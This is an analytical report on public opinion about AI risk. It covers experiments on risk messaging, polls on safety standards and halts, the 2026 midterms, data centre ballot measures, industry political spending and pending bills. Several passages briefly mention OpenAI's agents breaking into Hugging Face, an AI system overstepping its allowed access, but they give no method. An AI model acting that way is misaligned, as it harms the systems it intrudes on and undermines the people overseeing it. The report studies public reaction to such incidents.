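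How a story presents the victims also matters. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about an individual victim raised it more than those with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to warn about extinction, which would have eight billion victims rather than one.

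*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found that describing AI in human terms had at most a modest immediate effect on readers' opinions, whereas a text that warned of AI's dangers changed those opinions substantially. In the experiments reported in *The As-If Machine* (2026), a distant policy risk felt closer to people after they worked with an AI to write a scenario in which the risk affected their own lives. The researchers didn't check whether the feeling lasted, and they warn that a personal story can overshadow the political problem it is meant to illustrate.

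A real incident may persuade people more than any story. In late July 2026 the research firm Engagious ran "dial tests", in which focus groups of conservatives and liberals turned a dial to rate a message as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the second round in August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Many participants were horrified and no longer found catastrophic risk implausible.

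This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. But most participants had not heard of the break-in before they joined the group. If the same was true nationally, that would help explain why the polls moved so little over the summer.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

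Some critics fear that the extinction argument draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in a reply. Researchers can test whether people who have just read about extinction care less about present harms, as the critics' fear predicts.

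Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, all on one subject: extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in tone or politics.

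The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by about that much if one reader in four gave a rating one point higher. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
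|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% significance test by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45), so they corrected for this. After correction, the only clearly significant change in the table is the rise of 0.18, which is the opposite of what the critics predicted.

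The critics' best evidence is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which only just missed significance after the correction. People who had read about extinction may have cared less about present harms, or biased software may have seemed less serious by comparison. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. The two results average to a drop of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real. Whatever they had read, people still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

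*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes further than the evidence. A survey respondent can rate two dangers highly, but a legislature that spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend the same afternoon on deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but not that they settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The title of Hoes and Gilardi's article denies any distraction, but in a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

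Some people argue that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms by making AI sound powerful, which attracts hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since its success could have caused both the investment and the alarm. The paper accepts that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. Researchers would have to look at budgets and committee schedules to find out whether talk of extinction has taken money or time away from other issues.

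### Which message would people act on?

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

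In the simplest form of the method, a message's score is the number of times people choose it as the best minus the number of times they choose it as the worst. If a message appears 100 times, and people call it the best 40 times and the worst 15 times, it scores 25.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Extinction scored lowest overall and was last or second-to-last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

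These scores are relative, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have led people to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action". They measured which messages people thought would move them, and people are often wrong about that. They didn't measure concern about extinction or belief in it, and they didn't measure action, because participants were given nothing to sign. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about their jobs rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so the winning theme might lead more people to retrain than to protest.

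The result also counts against the team's idea that people avoid reminders of death, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of their psychological explanations applies to AI.

Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI risk. The others work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last. But they have a strategy to promote, and Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* presents the test as confirming it.

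### From belief to action

An argument can convince people that extinction is likely without turning many of them into campaigners. In The Argument's poll, voters who expected extinction were only one or two percentage points more likely than everyone else to rank AI among their top two issues. If a talk convinced 100 people that extinction is likely, and they then ranked issues as existing believers do, only one or two more of them would treat AI as a priority than before. This estimate may be too low, because people who have just spent an evening on the subject probably hold the belief more firmly than people who only selected it in a poll.

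Trippenbach and colleagues say that films can mobilise the public, and one of their examples is *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change. The psychologist Jessica Nolan, whose study they cite, found that viewers knew more, worried more and were more willing to reduce their emissions after seeing it. But a month later, that willingness had not necessarily turned into action.

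We have much less evidence about films on AI. *The AI Doc*, a documentary released in March 2026, directed viewers to a website, and Slashdot reported that 6,948 people had signed up there. We can't tell whether that is a lot without knowing how many people saw the film and how many of the 6,948 were already campaigners.

Researchers could properly measure whether people act on what they hear. In an experiment on political persuasion with 8,000 participants, conversations with an AI led more people to sign petitions, and the researchers counted a signature only if the person completed every step on the petition's website. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some of their participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article does not report whether the headlines affected signing. Most experiments on AI warnings have measured opinions within minutes of the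 warning, so it is also unclear how long the effects last.

The message that best convinces people of a danger may not be the one that gets them to act. Stanford researchers tested 17 kinds of climate message on 31,324 Americans and found that positive messages did the most to prompt collective action, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). If AI is similar, a campaigner might need a frightening message to establish the danger and then a hopeful one. The script that Engagious recommends follows this pattern, starting with jobs and children, moving on to the break-in at Hugging Face and then to future catastrophes, and ending with specific safety measures. In the first round, participants supported such measures whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants only those measures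 may not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely.

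## What do people want done about it?

Even people who are hopeful about AI often want more rules for it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in the first round of its survey, in February and March, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount, and 8% said it had done too much. Among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% still said "too little".

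Pollsters have asked people, almost always in the United States, about measures ranging from safety standards to a ban on superintelligence. Milder measures tend to be more popular, but the answers also depend heavily on which alternatives the pollster offers.

### Standards, tests and a slower pace

Very few Americans oppose the mildest measures. A Quinnipiac University poll in late September 2026 found that 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. The word "guardrails" is vague, but 86% also supported the more specific step of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and only 9% opposed it.

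Most people also want companies to test models before releasing them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which 71% supported mandatory safety tests before release and 13% opposed them. After reading that critics feared too much government influence over private companies, 59% supported having government experts run tests focused on national security.

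Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) shows that 76% of adults wanted companies to prove their systems safe before releasing them. Nobody knows how to prove that a large AI model is safe, so a law requiring literal proof could stop every release. Respondents probably had in mind tests more like the trials of a new drug.

Quinnipiac also offered four options for the pace of development. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one. People who want to stop would presumably prefer a slowdown to the current pace, so about 77% wanted at least a slowdown. CBS News similarly summed up its own September poll as showing that Americans want to slow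 AI development but not stop it.

This preference predates the break-ins of summer 2026. In July 2023, 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up, according to Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants*.

### How many want a halt?

Between 21% and 82% of respondents favour halting some kind of AI development until it is safe, depending on the question. The table adds a 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, described in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), and uses the question wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

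| Poll | The halt | The alternative | Chose the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves they would be safe | Mandatory guardrails | 21% |
| Quinnipiac, Sept. 2026 | Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated | Slow down, keep the current pace or go faster | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban as in the top row | No regulation | 63% |
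| Future of Life Institute, Sept.–Oct. 2025 | Pause advanced AI immediately until it is proven safe | No pause | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Build nothing smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control | Disagree with the statement | 82% |

The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters twice about almost exactly the same ban, once with no regulation as the alternative and once with guardrails. At least 42% chose the ban only when the alternative was no regulation. Similarly, 57% wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was one with guardrails. Much of the apparent support for bans therefore comes from people who want some kind of rule and will accept a ban if they can't have anything milder.

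The guardrails in the question were very attractive, however. Companies would have to prevent their models from evading human control, which almost everyone wants. Voters did not hear that researchers don't yet know how to guarantee this. If no company could meet that requirement for a more powerful model, the guardrails would amount to a ban.

This may also explain why at least 48% of voters agreed that companies should build nothing smarter than humans until they can control it, yet rejected the ban. They may have expected guardrails to provide that control, or thought that a system could be more powerful than today's without being smarter than a person. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out.

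The results of 63% and 64% would be the better guide to public opinion if Congress had to choose between a halt and leaving things as they are, but the results of 21% and 30% would be better if it could also vote for a bill on safety standards.

Probably only a minority of people want to prohibit superintelligence for good, but their number is harder to estimate. The Future of Life Institute reports that 64% of adults either opposed superhuman AI outright or wanted nobody to build it without proof that people could control it safely. That figure combines people who would accept a safe superintelligence with people who would not accept one at all. The institute separates the two groups for AI that merely matches human experts, where 17% said never and 40% wanted a halt until it was safe. In another poll, which the AI Policy Institute commissioned in September 2023, 63% of voters said regulation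 should actively prevent superintelligence. Vox concluded that Americans by and large "don't want it", but many of those voters might have accepted it if shown that it was safe.

### What if it costs something?

Quinnipiac told respondents that safety standards might slow AI down. About 77% of the same respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, so the question didn't test whether most people would accept a drawback in exchange for safety. The 2025 Axios Harris poll has the same weakness, since it also presented slower progress as the drawback. According to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred fast progress with mistakes.

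Competition with China is a more serious objection to slowing down. In its September 2023 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked about this argument in five different ways, and Vox reported that a majority rejected it every time. For example, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models could become even if American companies risked falling behind China, and 14% disagreed.

Other polls have since found similar results. In December 2025, about eight in ten voters told Fox News they preferred careful AI development to rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In September 2026, 81% of respondents told Quinnipiac that safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

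Many people who put safety first also think it's important to keep competing with China. El Balad reports that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought so, which means at least half of the sample held both views. In the AP-NORC poll that month, slightly under half called competing with China extremely or very important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Los Angeles Times that she didn't see why the United States should be less humane about AI just because another country was developing it.

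China may be a more persuasive objection to international agreements. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards with other countries, and mentioned opponents' fears that these would give foreign governments influence over American companies and slow progress while China carried on without restrictions. Only 55% supported the standards and 26% opposed them. Among Republicans, 49% were in favor and 33% against. We can't tell how much the mention of China affected these results, because the institute did not ask about the same standards without the objections. In the same survey, 71% thought it more important to keep powerful AI from America's enemies and maintain the country's strategic advantage than to give developers freedom to innovate. Many voters seem to want the country to stay ahead without believing that this requires leaving companies alone.

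Pollsters have paid less attention to the benefits people might lose. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 35.6% of Americans thought it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given its potential benefits. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research. Telling people that a halt would delay new cancer treatments by five years could therefore reduce support for a halt more than any mention of China has, but none of these pollsters tested this.

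### Whom do people trust to act?

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"). Only 3% trusted them a lot. Trust in businesses that use AI is similarly low. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still more than in 2023 and 2024.

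Many people want the government to set safety standards for AI despite having little faith in it. In the June poll, 62% of voters preferred safety standards set by the government and 24% preferred standards set by companies. But Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had hardly changed since 2023. The Los Angeles Times reports that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

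People can consistently want a regulator and expect it to do a poor job. A tenant who suspects her landlord has botched the wiring will want the city to inspect it, even if she thinks the inspectors are overworked, because an overworked inspector catches more faults than no inspector would. But a landlord who is willing to hide his mistakes from her will probably hide them from the inspector too. Distrust of AI companies can likewise make rules seem both more necessary and less likely to succeed.

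Economists have found this combination in other industries. Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared countries in 2010 and found that people who trusted others less wanted more government regulation, even where they knew the government was corrupt.

Some people might trust rules more if neither politicians nor companies were in charge. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies a very close second. The companies that develop AI came fourth, according to the institute's full report. But scientific organisations can't fine a company or shut down a data centre, so a government would still have to enforce their decisions.

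### Do campaigners' polls give different answers?

The AI Policy Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Demand Progress are campaigning groups, so they have reasons to want alarming results. But on most subjects their figures are close to those from universities and news organisations.

| Subject | Advocacy groups | Universities and news organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must meet safety requirements | AI Policy Institute 78% (over no regulation), Demand Progress 76% | Quinnipiac 86% |
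| Careful development matters more than speed | AI Policy Institute, in TIME 75% of each party | Fox News about 80% |
| AI should develop faster, or as fast as possible | Future of Life Institute 5% | Quinnipiac, in El Balad 5% |
| Distrust of people who run technology companies | AI Policy Institute, in Axios 82% (to regulate AI) | Quinnipiac 74% |
| Halt until AI is safe | Future of Life Institute 64% | Quinnipiac 30% |

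The polls asked different questions, so a gap of a few points means little. But Quinnipiac found more support for safety requirements than either advocacy group did, which is hard to explain if campaigners had invented the demand for them. The only large gap is in support for a halt, and the AI Policy Institute's own results show that changing the answer options can produce a gap that large. Sponsors do choose those options, though. The Future of Life Institute asked about a pause without offering a milder rule as an alternative, and found strong support. The AI Policy Institute says that voters prefer safeguards to a ban. That matches the moderate course that its director, Daniel Colson, described to TIME in 2024 as a "third way".

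Poll results also vary on how far the parties differ. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", because 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred guardrails to no regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record under a Republican president, so some were probably judging Trump. Even so, when Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in each of eight policy areas, the parties were closest on AI regulation.

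## Does public worry lead to safety measures?

Most Americans say they want safety rules for AI. But a month after the November 2026 midterm elections, members of Congress still had no clear consensus on what a federal law should contain, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Even popular ideas are often delayed like this, and political scientists have long studied what makes politicians act on public opinion.

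### When does opinion move policy?

In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the research and found that public opinion had a measurable effect on policy in about three-quarters of the cases tested. The effect was stronger on issues that mattered more to the public, and it usually remained when researchers allowed for the influence of organised groups. Three years later, Burstein argued that such estimates were too high, because researchers can only study issues that pollsters have asked about, and pollsters mostly ask about prominent issues.

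Salience matters because politicians respond to how many votes an issue will change. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 70,000 favour an AI safety law and 20,000 oppose it. If 1,000 of the supporters and 3,000 of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, the representative is 2,000 votes better off opposing a law that most of her constituents want.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared disputes over corporate takeover rules in several countries and concluded in 2011 that business usually gets its way on issues that few voters follow. On those issues, legislators rely on lobbyists, who know the subject better than they do. When the public starts to pay attention, that expertise gives lobbyists much less influence.

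The best-known evidence that ordinary voters have little influence is a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened. After they controlled for what affluent Americans and interest groups wanted, what the average citizen wanted made almost no difference.

Critics replied that affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same thing, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes the government followed. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the questions. The affluent got the result they wanted in 53% of those cases and the middle class in 47%. Omar Bashir also showed that the statistical model could miss real influence by average citizens. But the critics did not overturn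 a simpler finding in the same data, that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

Competition between parties can overcome this inertia if one party thinks the issue can win it votes. Neither party has yet convinced the public that it would handle AI better. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, according to the Los Angeles Times. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped. Either party could therefore gain by taking up the issue. But if only one does, its opponents may start to oppose safety rules simply because that party wants them.

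### Did AI decide the midterms?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44.

In a poll of voters by the research firm SSRS, 23% called AI and data centres crucial to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites the combined figure of 56% and concludes that concern about AI played a "seminal role" in the elections. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying that AI came last among the things that drove votes, at 1%.

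Both figures can be right because, as with causes of extinction, people can rate several issues highly but choose only one as the most important. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked registered voters about 16 issues. AI was very important to the vote of 44% of them, but that put it in 11th place, far behind the economy at 84%.

The percentages for all 16 issues add up to 823%, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. If each voter picked one of those issues at random, AI would get roughly 5% (44 ÷ 823). But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena in which under 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. So most people who considered AI very important must have considered something else more important.

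The economy also came first in other polls that made people choose a top issue. Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump's 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026) describes a J.L. Partners survey in which 33% picked the economy or the cost of living and no other issue got more than 9%. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most voters in an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 named either the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue.

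| Poll | What voters did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| SSRS | Rated AI and data centres as a factor in their vote | Crucial 23%, major 33% |
| Pew | Rated the importance of 16 issues | Very important 44% |
| *New York Times* and Siena | Chose the most important issue | Under 1% |
| Cygnal | Named what drove their vote | 1% |

None of these polls shows how many votes AI changed, because a voter can call AI crucial and still vote for their usual party. In the states the Cato Institute examined, voters who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor leaned towards Democratic candidates. But Pew had found before the election that 54% of Democratic voters considered AI very important, compared with 34% of Republican voters, so this lean could exist even if AI changed nobody's vote.

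Democrats would probably have won anyway. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. About four in ten voters told the Associated Press they had voted partly to express opposition to Trump. J.L. Partners calculated that the national vote moved 15 points towards the Democrats and that turnout accounted for 10 of those points, mainly because many of Trump's 2024 voters stayed home.

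A politician may still worry about a small group of voters. If 1% of voters switched from one candidate to the other over AI, the margin between them would change by two points, which is enough to decide a close race. Politicians also respond to what they believe moved voters, and interested parties began arguing about that on election night. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Alex Bores, a former New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law, calling an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign". If enough members of Congress believe him, they may avoid such an alliance even if he is wrong.

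### What were the data centre votes about?

On election day, voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies use to train and run their models. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Other tallies differ slightly, presumably because they include different kinds of measure.

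The places that voted were not typical of the country. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot. A petition is most likely to succeed where many people are already angry. The Cato Institute counted 21 of the successful restrictions in Ohio alone. But national polls also show widespread opposition. Reuters (2026) reported in June that 57% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their community, while 14% were fine with having one nearby. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that 55% of Republicans, about 76% of independents and 85% of Democrats were opposed in Quinnipiac's September poll.

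Most of the reasons people gave for opposing data centres had nothing to do with superintelligence. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and secretive officials. In the Reuters poll, 77% were worried that AI would make electricity more expensive. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that Angela Huffman, who helped organise opposition in Upper Sandusky, does not oppose AI in general. Nearly 77% of voters there approved a ban.

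The measures fit these reasons. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the most common measure capped a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Others limited the size of buildings, protected farmland or gave residents a say in large projects. A voter worried about her well and a voter afraid of superintelligence would both have voted for the cap, but the first would be satisfied if the data centre went to the next county, while the second would not want it built anywhere.

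Feelings about AI played some part in the opposition to data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI did harm were more likely to oppose a local data centre. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, support for a local ban fell by 19 points when the alternative included AI guardrails. Support would not have fallen that much if people objected only to water use, unless they assumed that the guardrails covered water too.

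At a *Newsweek* webinar that Mills covered, Buchanan described focus groups in which people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether companies would use them for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were less angry about any particular use of AI than about a world that was changing too fast and slipping out of their control. That concern is closer to worry about superintelligence than concern about electricity bills is, but it is still far from expecting extinction. No published exit poll seems to have asked people who opposed data centres whether they were thinking of superintelligence, so we don't know how many were, though the available evidence suggests few.

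The votes will probably do little to slow AI. Ohio has more than 200 data centre projects planned or under construction, and WVXU expects those that already have permits to go ahead largely as planned. Companies can also build elsewhere. The National Law Review suggests that owners of existing sites may be able to charge higher rents, because the new limits will protect them from competition.

The votes may matter more as a warning to politicians. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned new data centres and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta. But no politician is known to have lost office for ignoring superintelligence.

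### Money on both sides

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI policy in the midterms. Public First, which is not the London polling firm of the same name, wants stricter rules and gets some of its money from Anthropic and Dario Amodei. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results shortly after the election:

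| Network | Spent | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 (85%) |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is poor evidence of influence, because the network backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help. According to Miller and colleagues, both networks concentrated on the primaries and largely stayed out of the general election.

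Their biggest fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. He lost, although Public First spent more. But the fight also lost Leading the Future some of its support. OpenAI's employees protested, Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million, and the group's only named Democratic donor later said he would not give again.

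Spending did not reliably win agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. In the data centre campaigns, the industry and its allies outspent local groups by about 100 to 1, according to an estimate that Capital B attributes to the campaign Data Center Resistance. Data Center Resistance has a reason to exaggerate, but even at 10 to 1 the industry and its allies would have spent far more, and they lost nearly every vote. Culpepper's theory predicts this, because voters were paying attention and made the decision themselves.

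Money should be more effective in Congress, where opponents can stop a bill by blocking it at any one stage. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so even if every Democrat supports a safety law, at least four Republicans must join them. If Trump vetoes it and everyone votes, supporters need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Leading the Future could therefore block a safety law by keeping a few dozen legislators from changing sides, even if it doesn't persuade the public that AI is safe.

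Both networks rely largely on money from the technology industry, and ordinary people who fear superintelligence have nothing comparable. Their protests have also been small. In September 2025, hunger strikers outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind demanded a halt, but neither company stopped its work. The London march of February 2026 drew about 300 people.

### Who pushed for the measures so far?

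In California, public support was not enough to make an AI safety bill law. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophes and to be able to shut the models down. Most polls found majority support for the bill, except one commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

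A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. National polls showed no large change in opinion over that year. But the new bill required less of companies, it followed a report by experts Newsom had chosen, and Anthropic had endorsed it. Voters may have made some kind of law likely, but developers seem to have had more influence over its contents.

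Campaigners supplied most of the early pressure for another Californian bill, SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in early 2025. A nonprofit called Fathom promoted the idea behind it. In the original version, the state would authorise private organisations to inspect AI models, and developers who passed would get some protection in court if their models hurt someone. Because companies stood to benefit, the bill could attract support without a public outcry. Few voters had probably heard of it, and McNerney introduced it more than a year before the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. One danger is that inspectors competing for developers' business may try to win it by being lenient.

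The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 seems to have owed more to incidents and developers than to public worry. In the ten weeks before it, OpenAI had revealed the break-ins, more than 1,200 AI workers had asked for the means to slow down, and Amodei, Altman and Musk had publicly supported a slower pace. Trump signed the accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to the Associated Press, it relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

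Voters may have added some pressure, since the election was a few weeks away and two-thirds of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But if voters had been the main force, we would expect the accord to be closer to the mandatory standards that large majorities favoured. Trump has instead encouraged what he calls "self-policing". The accord leaves room for regulation later, but it also lets politicians say they have already done something.

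### Congress after the election

In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) predicted that warnings of an existential threat would not move Congress before the election, and that the only measure with a plausible chance was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. On November 9, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the costs of supplying data centres. Senators had introduced the bill in September, so it did not result from the election. But it was the first AI-related bill to make progress after the election, and it dealt with electricity costs rather than loss of control.

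Several bills do address the larger danger. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. According to Crowell & Moring, it would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would bar the release of a superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public. A third proposal would require developers to keep a working "kill switch".

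The FRONTIER Act came before the break-ins became public, so they can't explain why Obernolte introduced it, though they may have won it support. Since the election, the parties have disagreed more about the bill. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting it with tougher disclosure rules for AI systems that help to build their successors, and that Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. Before the new Congress meets on January 3, House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill from the summer, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That bill would give a federal centre for AI standards $100 million a year until 2029.

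Some of the remaining obstacles have little to do with public opinion. Members of Congress disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, but incoming heads of existing committees have lobbied against one because it would take some of their power. In a legislative framework published in March, the White House asked Congress to protect children, copyright and electricity customers, among other things. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might benefit from fitting their proposals to the framework, but that they could then struggle to convince voters that the law addressed all their concerns.

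More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate incidents quickly and help write bills. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for compulsory audits, is more optimistic about a federal law than she was a year ago, partly because the public is more engaged. The Cato Institute expects Congress to stall and the states to act instead. The states may well act first, since Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November.

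Congress can respond faster to scandal than to general worry. In November, lawmakers from both parties pushed for stricter limits on sales of AI chips to China, after reports that a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive. Such limits might slow AI development in China, but lawmakers seem to have revived them more out of concern about spying than fear of superintelligence.

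### The nuclear freeze

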